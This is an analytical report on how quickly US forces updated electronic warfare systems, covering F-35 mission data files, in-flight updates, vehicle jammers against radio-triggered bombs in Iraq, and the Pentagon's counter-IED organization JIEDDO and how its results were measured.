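The story is a commander's anecdote about a simulated battle, and he gave no figures for the losses. It is also weak evidence of how much the new file helped, because the pilots had already met the threat twice by the third mission and may have flown differently. The failure to load the file is more informative, because it happened even without a real enemy disrupting communications or attacking the base.

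Combat Shield, an Air Force organization, checks whether aircraft's electronic warfare equipment is ready for combat. Koslov told the conference that Combat Shield could not assess the F-35, because the aircraft's requirements had not included such a check. Even when maintainers loaded the right file, therefore, no one could confirm that the equipment using it was fully ready.

Koslov said the Air Force needed to practise the whole process. He planned a much larger exercise for December 2023, in which recordings made by fighters would lead to a new file for bombers. Unlike a test confined to Eglin, it could expose mistakes in passing files between units.

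### Trials of faster updating

Several trials have shortened particular parts of the cycle. In 2021 the Air Force updated an F-16's electronic warfare system while the aircraft was flying from Nellis. Staff at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, about 375 miles away, sent a new mission data file over the aircraft's existing satellite link. The file went to the equipment that controls the F-16's warning receivers, jammers and decoys. Engineers had modified a cockpit display's software for the test but did not need to change any hardware, according to The War Zone's *Electronic Warfare System On Air Force F-16 Gets Capability Update In Flight*.

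The Air Force said that the pilot could then correctly identify a threat previously unknown to the system. It believed this was the first time a fighter had received new software and gained a capability in flight. Like the test with the E-3G radar aircraft, this one removed the need to land before loading an update. It did not show that anyone could collect an unfamiliar signal and write an update for it during a single flight. The method also depends on satellite links that an enemy may attack. The Air Force called the test a proof of concept, and Fenner's account three years later shows that F-35 recordings, at least, were still retrieved only after the aircraft landed.

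The Angry Kitten trial of April 2022 tested faster reprogramming of a jamming pod. Angry Kitten began as a training pod that imitates enemy jamming, and Air Combat Command recommended converting four pods to jam real enemy radars. During a two-week assessment at China Lake in California, an F-16 flew 30 sorties with the combat version. Programmers watched how it performed against several threats, rewrote its mission data overnight and checked the improvement in flight the next day. Foose (2022), in *New combat POD System wakes up with software updates during test*, attributes the speed to the pod's design, which lets programmers change the government-owned software without altering the hardware or waiting for a contractor.

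The overnight changes also depended on earlier work. Several organizations had spent many months improving the jamming techniques, and engineers had tested the initial files in laboratories before the flights. The programmers also already knew the signals of the radars they were working against. The trial therefore shows how fast a prepared team can make changes within a tool's design when it can observe the results every day. In wartime, such a team would know much less about whether its jamming had worked. In August 2022 the experiment's manager said that the future of the combat pod was undecided.

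The 36th Electronic Warfare Squadron tried to save time on review. Under its Agile Integrated Reprogramming, specialists use a risk matrix to judge the dangers of releasing a file and explain them to the commander, who can decide whether to use it. This could help when the choice is between an imperfect file tonight and a better one next week, but it depends on how well the specialists can use unfinished tests to estimate the risk. A related scheme sends the file over secure commercial and government networks. The squadron tried parts of the process in exercises from Black Flag 22-1 to Red Flag 23-1. Aronson gave no update times and wrote in March 2023 that the process was still being tested.

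Aviation Week reported plans to test a system that would deliver updates to the F-35 within hours of detecting a new signal. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, has since demonstrated something similar with a machine-learning model instead of an ordinary library. In early 2026 the company announced that the model had helped an F-35 flying from Nellis identify otherwise ambiguous emitters and had shown its identification on the pilot's display. Afterwards, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes, and reloaded it for the next flight.

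People on the ground still made the change, but retraining the model replaced much of the programming. Lockheed Martin's announcement gives no error rates. Correct labels may also be hard to obtain in a war, when nobody can be sure what sent an unfamiliar signal. The company said the results would inform future development and possible integration into the aircraft, so the model was not yet part of the F-35's normal equipment.

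In March 2026 the software firm Defense Unicorns said it had installed and upgraded software on another fighter, the F-22, in minutes during a test with the Air Force. The test used a separate computing section of the aircraft built to open standards. Daigle (2026), in *Software delivery to F-22 accomplished with USAF, cybersecurity firm*, reports that pilots and maintainers might eventually make such updates themselves. The test did not involve threat data, but the same approach could save maintainers some of the hours they now spend loading it.

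### Updates during actual operations

There is much less evidence from combat than from trials. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, American officials said they had quickly updated Israel's F-35s. Losey (2023), in *US quickly updated Israeli F-35s after Hamas attack, officials say*, quotes Representative Rob Wittman, who said the F-35 program had moved at "breakneck speed" to supply capabilities and spare parts. Those capabilities may have included new mission data, but his description does not establish whether they did or how many hours the work took.

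Lockheed Martin also says it sent software updates over the air to American warships in the Red Sea so that their Aegis combat system could respond quickly to advanced drones and missiles. The claim is about use in an actual conflict, but Lockheed supplied the updates itself and does not say how long they took. Warships are also easier to update than fighters, because they can carry larger antennas and computers and engineers do not have to wait for them to land.

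Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reported that F-35s were flying missions over Iran in March 2026 while upgrades to their flight software had stalled. The test office had found that no new combat capability reached the F-35 fleet in fiscal year 2025. That finding concerns the aircraft's software and does not show how fast programmers were changing the mission data. With those upgrades stalled, crews over Iran who met a radar that behaved unexpectedly would have had to rely mainly on new mission data and changes in tactics.

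## Jammers against radio-controlled bombs in Iraq

Insurgents in Iraq often placed improvised explosive devices (IEDs), or homemade bombs, beside or under roads. With a radio trigger, an attacker could watch the road from a distance and choose which vehicle to hit. American forces used jammers to keep the radio command from reaching the bomb. They called this family of equipment CREW, short for counter radio-controlled IED electronic warfare. A bomb-maker could change his trigger by buying a different piece of consumer electronics, whereas governments take years to develop or buy the radars that threaten an F-35.

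### Blocking a band or responding to a signal

A jammer of this kind transmits on the frequency that the bomb's receiver uses, strongly enough that the receiver misses the command to detonate. The bomb stays armed, so after the convoy passes it is as dangerous as before to anyone who comes by without a jammer.

Some jammers transmit continuously across a whole band. They do not have to detect a signal first, so they can block fast signals, and they work against an unfamiliar trigger as long as it uses the band they block. However, they need a lot of power. If engineers divide the power of a single-band jammer equally among four bands, each band gets a quarter of it. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so the protected radius shrinks by about half. A stronger transmitter would restore the radius, but it would need more electricity and more room in the vehicle,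 and would jam more friendly radios.

Other jammers scan for signals and transmit only when they detect a suspicious one. They can then concentrate their power on that signal's frequency, which gives more range and causes less interference. But the jammer has to detect the signal, identify it and start transmitting before the bomb's receiver has received the full command. The more of the spectrum it has to search, the longer it takes to return to each part, and the more likely it is to miss a short signal. It also needs a rule for which signals to jam, which in a city full of telephones and radios raises the same matching problem as in the radar warning receiver.

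Jim Periard of SRC, which makes the Duke vehicle jammer, told the trade magazine Microwave Journal (2008) that a jammer on a Humvee moving at 50 miles an hour has to act very quickly. At that speed the vehicle covers 100 metres in about four and a half seconds.

Units could combine the two kinds of jammer, but then had to plan how they would work together on the road. Haystead, in *Defeat IED Mission Expands to Defensive Electronic Attack (DEA)*, describes convoy planning tools that the Pentagon produced for this purpose. Operators enter the kinds of jammer they have, the size of the area each one protects and the vehicles that carry them. They can then work out how far apart to drive so that the jammers cover the whole convoy.

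### Acorn and the early Warlocks, 2002 to 2005

When American troops went into Afghanistan in 2001, they had only a few short-range jammers against radio-controlled bombs, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*. They hardly needed more at first. Radio-triggered bombs began to appear there by the late summer of 2002, Rick Atkinson reported in a Washington Post series excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Weapon of Choice (Updated)* (2007). American forces counted fewer than two dozen IEDs of all kinds in Afghanistan that year. The radio-controlled ones were much more sophisticated than the trip-wire traps that troops usually found.

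By late 2002 the Navy had built a jammer called Acorn, which blanketed a set of radio frequencies with competing signals. It protected troops only against triggers that used those frequencies. Wilson Quarterly reports in a short second-hand account that bombers soon learned to switch frequencies, but it does not specify how long this took.

With so few bombs, a handful of people could still deliver new equipment to the troops in person. Dillon (2003), in *NAVEODTECHDIV Lauded for Warfighter Support*, describes a Navy captain and five civilians from the service's bomb-disposal technology division who had just returned from delivering equipment in Afghanistan. The release does not name the equipment, so it is unclear whether it included Acorn.

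Troops in Iraq soon needed far more jammers. Paul Plemmons of Sierra Nevada Corporation, a jammer manufacturer, told Microwave Journal that IEDs "really got on us in August of '03". Late that year the Army began ordering large numbers of a jammer called Warlock. Its manufacturer, EDO, could deliver it quickly because the company had adapted it from Shortstop, a device the Army already had for protecting troops from artillery. According to Wilson Quarterly, the Warlock Green model found the trigger's frequency and detonated the bomb early, much as Shortstop did to incoming shells, but Microwave Journal describes the Warlocks simply as jammers.

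Warlock was a stopgap. The early Green and Red models filled the passenger seat of a Humvee, so the crew had one fewer soldier and the driver had to operate the jammer as well as drive. The Navy's Ironwood and an Army design called ICE also fell short. Atkinson (2007) reported in *You can't armor your way out of this problem* that all of the thousands of jammers sent to Iraq and Afghanistan needed a vehicle, so none could help a soldier on foot. Representative Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, was aghast when he learned this.

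There were so many imperfect models partly because commanders had asked for them. In August 2004 General John Abizaid, who ran the war as head of US Central Command, said he would take any device or technique with a better than even chance of working. His staff called this "the 51 percent solution". This policy made sense while bombs were killing soldiers every week, and it resembles the Air Force's decision to release emergency mission data before finishing the tests. But each new device had its own coverage, faults and need for updates, which somebody had to track.

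Even when the military accepted new equipment quickly, it could be slow to improve it. *Buying Regs Gumming Up IED Fight* (2005) describes an upgrade to a jammer called Warlock-S. In February 2005 the Army told the manufacturer, TMC, that it needed a better device, and identified several "hard to kill" frequencies. TMC modified the jammer but had to wait to test it. The Army was preparing to award a contract for the next generation of jammers, worth perhaps several hundred million dollars, and officials worried that early access to the test chambers would give TMC an unfair advantage.

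TMC finally got its test in May, the same month the Army eliminated it from the competition. The company said the new version did well against several frequencies on the February list, but it could not block newer ones.

So three months passed before anyone finished testing an answer to the February list, and no soldier had the new version yet. The officials had a respectable reason for the delay, since fair competition is meant to get the Army a better jammer at a better price. But the Army was applying a rule suited to purchases that take years to a repair that troops needed at once.

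The bombers had no such procedures to follow. One source told Microwave Journal that the enemy "could shift tactics and techniques in weeks, where it took us months to adjust". If the bombers changed their triggers every three weeks and the Army needed three months to respond, the bombers would make about four more changes before the Army could counter the first. By the measure used earlier, the Army's countermeasures would never be current.

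That overstates the danger somewhat, because an old jammer still stopped bombers who had not changed their triggers. But there were many bomb-making cells, each with its own preferred trigger, and one convoy might cross the territory of several. Plemmons said that a bomber who lost one option could "go to his closet" for another. The jammers therefore had to block all the available triggers at once, because a bomber needed only one that worked.

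### One spreadsheet and 14 jammers

In the early spring of 2006, two people in Baghdad were largely responsible for keeping this equipment current. An Army intelligence officer kept a list of the radio frequencies that insurgents used to trigger bombs. The list had grown so large that its users called it the Mother of All Spreadsheets. A Navy electrical engineer compared the frequencies with the 14 kinds of jammer that coalition forces were using. Atkinson describes both as overworked in the passage that Small Wars Journal reprinted.

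Their work corresponds to the first two steps of the reprogramming cycle, detecting a change and judging its effect. Each new frequency had to be checked against the 14 kinds of jammer in service. Some might already block it, others might need a change of settings, and others might lack the hardware to reach it. A unit's safety on a particular road could therefore depend on which jammer it had. Like every threat library, the spreadsheet was limited to frequencies that somebody had already learned about.

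At that time a typical day in Iraq brought about 50 incidents, counting bombs that exploded and bombs that troops found first. Radio-controlled bombs made up 70% of all IEDs in some areas. That share can't be applied to the whole country, because cells in different places preferred different triggers. Atkinson also writes that "they" caused more than half of American combat deaths, but it is unclear whether he means radio-controlled bombs or all IEDs.

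Two people working in the same city as the units they supported could hear about a problem and pass on an answer without the chain of formal messages that the reprogramming centres at Eglin and Robins relied on. But nobody could expect them to keep up for long, and the Army had almost nobody else to assign after neglecting electronic warfare for years.

The Army borrowed electronic warfare officers from the Navy for Iraq, and the Air Force also helped, Colonel Laurie Moe Buckhout said in AFCEA's *Iraq Hones Army Electronic Warfare*. In 2006 Buckhout had set up a new Electronic Warfare Division on the Army staff to reduce casualties from IEDs, according to DVIDS's *Technology, Threats Accelerate Army Focus on Ground Electronic Warfare*. She planned for every battalion going to war to have at least one Army-trained electronic warfare officer. In some battalions in Afghanistan, that officer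 did all the electronic warfare work himself. He planned missions, trained the soldiers, looked after the jammers and dealt with the contractors who improved them.

The Army needed these officers to help soldiers use and maintain the jammers, as well as to track the enemy. Microwave Journal quotes a source saying that in the early days the Pentagon was "throwing boxes out there and telling soldiers to turn them on". The Army lacked the instruments to check whether a jammer's antenna left gaps in its coverage, and it provided hardly any training or maintenance for the equipment. One unit parked two vehicles side by side and used their antenna masts as football goalposts, until somebody explained that this might damage the electronics.

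### Jamming friendly radios

The early jammers relied on brute force and disrupted friendly and civilian systems nearby. AFCEA reports that they knocked out satellite navigation and Blue Force Tracking, which shows American units where their own side is. They also cut off Iraqi civilians' mobile phones and the communications of Red Crescent ambulance crews. In Urgent Communications' *Army's jamming strategy blows up*, Stu Timerman, who directed the Army's Spectrum Management Office, conceded that a jammer is meant to cause havoc. He said that three years earlier soldiers were dying "left and right" and the Army had to field something.

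Jammers could also interfere with each other. General Walter Buchanan, who commanded American air forces in the region, said that some had locked on to one another because of a lack of coordination, in remarks reposted by the website Wave Farm. A jammer that listens for signals is especially vulnerable, because it may treat a neighbour's transmission as a threat and use its power to jam it. Two devices that each work well alone may then protect a convoy less well together. Buchanan also worried that jamming might set off a bomb while American troops were close to it, and his staff changed their jamming plans when they knew people were near a bomb.

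Buchanan also described how crowded the airwaves had become. A Predator drone flying from Balad, the main American air base in Iraq, risked losing its control link 35 miles from base. In Afghanistan, where there was less radio traffic, the distance was 120 miles. Buchanan attributed the difference to all the radios and data links in similar bands as well as to jammers, so the figures do not isolate the jammers' effect.

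Because of the interference, soldiers in a convoy had to either leave the jammer on and perhaps lose their radio, or switch it off and risk being hit by a radio-controlled bomb. Some switched it off. Periard recalled a period in which soldiers "didn't want to use any system", and others doubted that the jammers worked at all. A jammer that was switched off gave no protection, just like the mission data file that nobody loaded at Red Flag.

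Soldiers' doubts were understandable, because when a jammer works, nothing happens, and the crew may never know that they drove past a bomb. Engineers wanted jammers that would report when they had detected or defeated a trigger, partly to build confidence. Later Duke systems kept a log of events, which the Army also hoped to use to identify new trigger signals.

Buckhout told AFCEA that the Army had largely resolved the interference and could now target particular threats while disturbing much less of the spectrum. But according to the same article, some friendly communications still suffered, the services' equipment did not always work together, and many units lacked enough jammers. Timerman said much the same as Buckhout, so the improvement was probably real, but both officials were describing their own programs.

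### Duke and the reprogrammable jammers

By early 2006 the stopgaps were clearly inadequate, and the Pentagon began to spend more heavily on replacements. One of these, Duke, was in use by 2007. Like the Warlocks, it was mainly for vehicles, but engineers could change much of what it did by changing its software. In June 2007 the Pentagon made the Navy the single manager of ground-based jammer technology for all the services (U.S. Navy, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, 2012). A single manager could at least try to stop the services from buying jammers that interfered with each other.

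The joint program called its generations of jammers "spirals". Spiral 2.1 was a vehicle jammer called CVRJ, for which Defense Industry Daily's *JCREW* lists contracts from 2007. Spiral 3.1 was Thor III, Sierra Nevada's jammer for soldiers on foot. Spiral 3.2, for vehicles, never advanced, while the Army kept upgrading its Duke jammer. Spiral 3.3 was the long-term project, a common design for vehicles, soldiers and fixed bases.

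The main advantage of the later systems was that many changes no longer required new hardware. Periard told Haystead in 2015 that SRC was continually developing new software and "loadsets" for the whole Duke family, from version 2 to version 5. A loadset does for a jammer roughly what the mission data file does for a warning receiver. If bombers moved to a frequency the hardware could already reach, engineers could respond by changing only the data. Sierra Nevada's chief engineer, John Russell, had argued for this kind of flexibility in 2008, when he said that troops could not carry "14 different pieces of equipment", each for one threat. Neither man said how long a new loadset took to write, test and install, so it is impossible to say whether the lag fell from months to weeks or less.

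Changing the hardware remained slow. The U.S. Army's *CREW*, an article from southern Afghanistan, reports that fitting a jammer to a vehicle took two to four hours and the centre at Kandahar fitted about ten a day. At that rate, a thousand vehicles would take 100 days. Designing the next generation took much longer. The Navy asked companies for ideas on Spiral 3.3 in February 2008. ASDNews (2015) reports that the joint system, which the Navy had designed for rapid improvement, received approval for operational testing in April 2015. American troops had left Iraq more than three years earlier, though some had since returned to fight Islamic State.

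The Navy's spokesman told Microwave Journal that the program's main goal was to stay ahead of the civilian telecommunications industry. The industry is arguably a better yardstick than the insurgents, because bombers chose their triggers from what shops sold. Their use of commercial products also makes the contest harder to win permanently, because manufacturers release new wireless products for reasons unrelated to bombs, and the jammers' designers have to consider each one as a possible trigger.

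### Fifty thousand jammers at a disputed price

Published totals for the cost of the jammers differ severalfold. *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (Atkinson, 2007) put spending on 14 types of jammer at more than $3 billion. *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* (Shachtman, 2011) reported that the Pentagon had bought more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion.

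Four more years of purchases explain some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Shachtman's figures imply a cost of about $340,000 per jammer and total spending on jammers of about $14 billion after 2007. That would be about as much as the Pentagon's main counter-bomb agency had for all its work through fiscal 2008. According to Atkinson, the agency spent nearly $10 billion in its first four years and had another $4.5 billion budgeted for fiscal 2008. Shachtman's total may include development, repairs and technicians, or other work against IEDs. His figure for the number of jammers is firmer, and it fits with what the Navy's spokesman said in 2008, that the equipment was on tens of thousands of vehicles and other platforms.

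### Wires, pressure plates and infrared sensors

In 2008 Russell said that bombers were "being driven away" from radio control and that the military should now concentrate on finding bombs as well as jamming them. He gave no percentage to compare with the 70% that Atkinson reported for some areas in 2006. Seven years later Colonel Jeffrey Church, who headed the Army's Electronic Warfare Division, told Haystead that the Army had become so good at defeating radio-controlled bombs that the enemy had moved on to other types. He thought victim-operated bombs were probably the most effective of these.

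The target sets off a victim-operated bomb, for example by driving over a pressure plate. An infrared trigger sets off the bomb when it senses a passing vehicle. With a command wire, a person still chooses when to detonate the bomb, but the signal travels through the wire instead of the air. None of these triggers uses a radio command that a jammer could block. Church said that the electromagnetic spectrum offered no opportunity to defeat the trigger's signal "because there is none".

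The jammers still left the bombers with worse options. Those who used wires risked capture. A pressure plate or an infrared sensor let a bomber leave, but he could no longer choose the target, and the bomb might kill a farmer or a shopkeeper before any soldier arrived. Radio had let bombers choose their targets from a distance, which is why so many cells used it while it worked.

Shachtman concluded that the jammers "eventually robbed the Iraq insurgency of its most potent weapon". The evidence supports the narrower claim that radio-controlled bombs became much less common. Soldiers and engineers agree on this, and the *CREW* article quotes a similar judgement from Afghanistan, where bombers knew that the Americans had "figured out" how to stop them. Many of these witnesses made or managed jammers, and ITT, the company that Shachtman says made most of the jammers, had invited him to hear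 its story. But the bombers' switch to less convenient triggers also suggests that the jammers worked, because the bombers had little reason to switch if the old triggers were still effective.

It is more doubtful that radio-controlled bombs were the insurgents' most potent weapon. In August 2005 a huge bomb under the road at Haditha killed 14 Marines in an armoured carrier. Atkinson reported in his article on the limits of armour that, by early summer 2007, such buried bombs were killing more American troops in Iraq than all other roadside bombs together. Some of them may have had radio triggers, since "buried" describes only where the bomb lay. Either way, the jammers had not ended the deadliest attacks. Bombing incidents of all kinds also roughly doubled, from about 50 a day in January 2006 to about 100 a day in 2007, while better jammers were arriving.

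In an interview for WBEZ's *U.S. Military Searches For A Device To Stop IEDs*, Shachtman said that the jammers took about four years to work and that, once they did, the number of soldiers hurt fell from 1,000 a month to a dozen. Casualties in Iraq did fall steeply after the middle of 2007, but Pentagon officials credited about 7,000 new armoured vehicles, more help from Iraqis, and better intelligence and training. Microwave Journal, which said that the jammers deserved more attention, claimed only that they had "played a part".

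It was hard to measure how many soldiers' lives the jammers saved. An analyst would need to know how many commands the jammers blocked, but blocked commands usually went unrecorded. A fall in radio-controlled attacks is also ambiguous, because the jammers may have saved the soldiers those bombs would have killed, or the same insurgent cells may have killed them in other ways.

The jammers stayed in service long after bombers switched to other triggers. In 2021, soldiers were still taking a course on them in Kuwait, and CENTCOM, the US command for the region, named Duke version 3 and CVRJ as the vehicle systems in use. Brian Duncan, an engineer who led jammer training in Afghanistan, had told DVIDS that insurgents would keep using radio-controlled bombs. If an army stopped carrying jammers because it met few of these bombs, bombers would have a reason to use them again.

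## The Pentagon's counter-bomb organization and the record in Iraq

The United States used more than jammers against roadside bombs. The Army and the Marine Corps were also buying robots and armour and changing how they trained their troops, and several other offices were examining captured bombs. Nobody coordinated all this work until February 2006, when the Pentagon gave the job to a new permanent agency, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO).

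### From a task force of 12 to $4 billion a year

The bomb threat had grown too large for several smaller efforts to handle. According to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009), bomb incidents aimed at coalition forces in Iraq rose from 22 in June 2003 to more than 600 in June 2004 and more than 2,000 in June 2006. The Army had set up a 12-member task force in October 2003, with $20 million and no authority over the other services. Its commander thought he could mitigate the threat within six months, according to *Defeating the IED* (Carr, 2011), a thesis by a Marine officer who had worked on counter-bomb operations in Iraq.

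In June 2004 General Abizaid asked the Pentagon for something like the Manhattan Project. The Pentagon turned the Army's group into a joint task force with $100 million, and in 2005 raised its budget to $1.3 billion. Carr repeats a Newsweek account of the task force's first meeting, where generals, an admiral and many colonels spent about an hour and a half discussing four bomb-sniffing dogs that the Air Force was to give the Army. Nobody in the room could authorise the $35,000 needed to fly the dogs to Iraq.

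The task force also had trouble keeping qualified people because it was temporary, which was one reason for making it permanent. By 2008 JIEDDO had a staff of 3,100 and spent more than $4 billion a year.

Congress gave JIEDDO unusually flexible money. The services normally plan their budgets years ahead and need approval from congressional committees to move large sums between categories. JIEDDO had three years to spend each appropriation, and the Secretary of Defense could shift the money among research, purchases, operations and personnel without that approval. JIEDDO officials thought this flexibility was critical to working quickly. Carr accepted that they might be right but called the arrangement "a recipe for fraud, waste, and abuse". Congress required monthly reports on the spending.

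By the end of fiscal 2011, JIEDDO had received over $18 billion, according to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012). A separate task force received more than $40 billion between fiscal 2005 and 2010 for mine-resistant armoured trucks (MRAPs).

Government Executive's *House-passed bill would ramp up IED office oversight* (2008) reports that the House voted to withhold at least half of JIEDDO's unspent funds for that year, and half of the next year's $2.5 billion, until the office explained its investment strategy.

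### Defeat the device, attack the network, train the force

JIEDDO divided its work into three lines of effort. *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (House Armed Services Committee, 2008) reports that 56% of its budget for fiscal 2007 and 2008 went to defeating the device, 30% to attacking the network and 12% to training the force. The rest went to staff and buildings.

Defeating the device meant stopping a planted bomb from exploding, or limiting the harm if it did. By late 2008 JIEDDO had fielded more than 37,000 jammers and spent over $2.3 billion on jamming, far less than Shachtman's total for the whole Pentagon. It also paid for countermeasures against triggers that jammers could not stop, including a vehicle attachment that raked up command wires. When bombers began using infrared sensors, soldiers put a glow plug, the heating element that helps start a diesel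 engine, inside an ammunition can and hung the can in front of their vehicle so that the heat would set off the bomb early. JIEDDO refined the idea into a device called the Rhino.

Attacking the network meant finding the people who paid for, built and planted the bombs. JIEDDO's deputy director, Robert Keesee, said in AFCEA's *Improvised Explosive Devices A Multifaceted Threat* that as many as 160 main groups in Iraq used the bombs. JIEDDO ran an intelligence centre that combined reports from many agencies and answered about 170 requests a month from units in the field. It also paid for engineers and analysts to join the teams that searched blast sites for fingerprints and other signs of a particular bomb-maker.

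JIEDDO built practice roads lined with hidden mock bombs and sent new information about enemy methods to the centres that prepared units for deployment.

At first, almost 80% of the money went toward preventing explosions or limiting their effects. By 2008 that share had fallen to about half, because officials had concluded that protection alone left the bombers free to try again.

### Target times and actual times

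JIEDDO aimed to find and develop a countermeasure within 4 to 12 months, and to deploy and assess it within 12 to 24. It also wanted to approve funding to field an idea within 45 days of a favourable response to it. Keesee told AFCEA that even this would be too slow for some threats.

These were goals, and actual times are harder to find. JIEDDO officials told the House Armed Services Committee that a formal procedure adopted in 2007 had cut the time from recognising a threat to deploying a response "from years to months". Marine Corps officials told GAO that their own urgent-request process, which predated JIEDDO, sometimes delivered equipment within several weeks.

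The MRAP went from request to production in less than a year, which Carr says no major Pentagon purchase had done since the Second World War. But the services had long hesitated to request it, partly because they doubted they would need such heavy trucks in other wars. Like the Air Force's deadlines, the figure excludes the delay before the official start.

The enemy could change much faster. Defence officials said that protective equipment sometimes seemed less effective after only a few months of use, according to *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq and Afghanistan* (Wilson, 2007), a report by Congress's research service.

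This may be why Carr thought JIEDDO's simpler projects worked best. He named armour, closed-circuit cameras and mine rollers, which are heavy wheels pushed ahead of a truck to set off pressure plates. Armour helps against a bomb whether the trigger is a telephone or a wire, so engineers don't have to update it each time the bombers change triggers. But armour has limits, since bombers can use a larger or different kind of charge. Some officials warned that MRAPs might need extra armour against charges that shoot a jet of molten metal.

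### What happened after delivery

JIEDDO planned to support each successful project for two years and then hand it to one of the services. The service could pay for it from its ordinary budget or from war funding, which Congress might not renew the following year. For fiscal 2010, JIEDDO recommended war funding for 19 projects worth $233 million and ordinary funding for three worth $4.5 million. GAO therefore found that funding for most of the transferred projects was not assured.

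The Army and Navy rejected or postponed 16 projects that JIEDDO had hoped to hand over in fiscal 2011. JIEDDO then had to either end them or keep paying for them, which left less money for new threats. It also gave Army training centres replica MRAPs and other equipment without first arranging who would maintain them. The upkeep came to $12.7 million, which the Army had not planned for.

Maintaining old equipment mattered because bombers rarely gave up a method for good. Keesee said that bombs JIEDDO thought it had defeated a couple of years earlier kept coming back, and that it knew of no radio trigger that bombers had stopped using.

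Some equipment arrived quickly but did not suit the troops. In 2007 JIEDDO sent a portable jammer to Iraq after an urgent request, but soldiers found it too heavy to carry on top of their body armour. At least 20 design changes were proposed for a vehicle jammer after the Pentagon awarded the contract. The jammer had trouble in high temperatures and interfered with satellite navigation. Army officials said they could have put it to use sooner with more say in the changes.

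The auditors also found duplicated work. JIEDDO approved three training projects without consulting the Army office responsible for coordinating such efforts, and the Army later refused to take over any of them. Two of the projects, including a $19.1 million site for practising searches, were similar to work the Army was already doing. In its 2012 report, GAO identified six systems, costing about $104 million in total, that emitted energy to neutralise bombs and might duplicate each other. JIEDDO had tried at least three databases for tracking the Pentagon's projects and abandoned them all.

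Slow buying was mainly a problem before JIEDDO existed, although companies complained early on that the organization took too long to judge their proposals. Disputes over upkeep and unwanted projects came after delivery, and faster development would not have settled them. Duplication occurred partly because JIEDDO sometimes saved time by skipping the reviews that might have caught it.

The Pentagon defended that choice by telling GAO that full consultation before funding could delay equipment that would save lives. That argument is persuasive for a jammer that commanders need at once, but much less so for a training site like one the Army was already building. The Pentagon also complained that the auditors had concentrated on a handful of troubled projects. That complaint is partly fair, since the examples do not show how often such problems occurred.

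### Measuring success in Iraq

JIEDDO could count what it did, such as how many requests its intelligence centre answered, but had difficulty showing what difference this made. The House Armed Services Committee concluded that JIEDDO's statistics did not accurately reflect its performance. GAO found that JIEDDO's 2007 plan had no measures of results. The next plan had some, but JIEDDO stopped using them after deciding that they were not relevant to its goals.

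JIEDDO's mission made this harder, because the Pentagon had told it to defeat bombs "as weapons of strategic influence" but never set goals for judging whether it had succeeded.

Three measures give a rough picture of the record in Iraq. The first is attacks per casualty, the number of bomb attacks divided by the number of troops killed or wounded in them. A higher figure means each attack does less harm on average. Shell (2017), a Navy bomb-disposal officer who had served in both wars, writes in *How the IED Won* that this figure rose from 5 to 20.

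The second measure is the find-and-clear rate, the share of bombs that troops find and make safe before they explode. Shell reports that the rate rose from 40% in the earliest months of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to 60% by the end of 2011.

The third is the total number of attacks, which Shell says began to fall steeply in June 2007. In *Rethinking IED Strategies*, Moulton (2009) puts the start of the decline in July and says attacks fell from 100 a day to about 60.

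Officials gave different figures for the first measure. Metz (2008), testifying to Congress as JIEDDO's director, said that each bomb had caused more than one casualty in June 2003, but that by 2008 the enemy had to plant over nine to cause one. His figures may differ from Shell's partly because Shell wrote long after American troops had left Iraq. Metz also chose a starting month with only 22 incidents, so a few bad explosions could have changed the average a great deal. Both accounts show an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

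The drop in casualties also depends on what Shell counted as an attack. Suppose insurgents planted 100 bombs in each period, and 60 went off in the early period and 40 in the later one. If he counted only explosions, his figures would imply that casualties fell from 12 to two. If he also counted bombs that troops found first, they would imply a fall from 20 to five.

Carr objected to using attacks per casualty as a test of success because the enemy could make up for weaker results by planting more bombs. Incidents in Iraq more than tripled between June 2004 and June 2006, so casualties per attack had to fall by about 70% to keep total casualties level.

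### Why the attacks fell

Armour and jammers explain the fall in harm per attack better than they explain the fall in attacks. They protect people once a bomb is in place, and insurgents had kept planting more bombs while this protection improved. The timing also counts against the MRAP as the cause of the turn in June 2007, since Wilson wrote that August that the Army expected its first large deliveries in October.

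Work against the networks could have reduced the number of attacks directly. Metz said that over 18 months JIEDDO's intelligence centre had supported 213 missions that killed or captured 691 "high-value" terrorists, insurgents and criminals. Keesee added that insurgents were planting bombs less carefully, which made the bombs easier to find. One would expect this if skilled bomb-makers were dying or hiding. But the figures do not show how many of the 213 missions would have succeeded without JIEDDO's help, or how quickly the groups replaced the people they lost.

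Two much larger changes took place during the same 18 months. The United States increased its troops in Iraq by about 15% in the "surge" of 2007, and Sunni tribesmen increasingly turned against the insurgency and worked with the Americans. Shell dates the start of this movement, the Awakening, to June 2007, although tribal leaders in Anbar province had begun to organise the year before. He thinks the change in relations between the troops and the population made the greatest difference. People who no longer support the insurgents can report bombs and refuse to shelter the men who plant them.

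Carr reached a similar view, partly because all forms of violence in Iraq had fallen, including the killing of civilians. This is good evidence that something broader than jammers and armour contributed to the decline, since neither would stop insurgents from shooting civilians. The effects of the extra troops and the tribes overlapped, so this evidence does not separate them.

Moulton noted that the United States spent $3.63 billion on a largely technical effort in 2006, yet attacks did not begin to fall until July 2007. He urged commanders to find out what caused the decline. One way would be to compare districts where equipment, extra troops and tribal support arrived at different times, using detailed records like the 2006 to 2014 records from Afghanistan that researchers later studied.

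### Did the bomb win anyway?

Shell argues that the bomb won strategically even though American forces got better at surviving it. His case rests partly on cost. A $265 bomb could disable a $525,000 armoured vehicle, and bombs became cheaper over the wars while armour, jammers and detectors became more expensive. Even at 20 bombs per disabled vehicle, insurgents would spend $5,300, about 1% of the vehicle's price.

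The protective measures also hindered the campaign. American troops needed to win Iraqis' trust, but the bombs led them to travel fast in closed armoured vehicles, and concrete walls 12 feet high divided Baghdad. Clearing a bomb only restored a road to its earlier condition, so the insurgents could try again the next night. Each explosion also gave them a video that might persuade Americans to give up the war.

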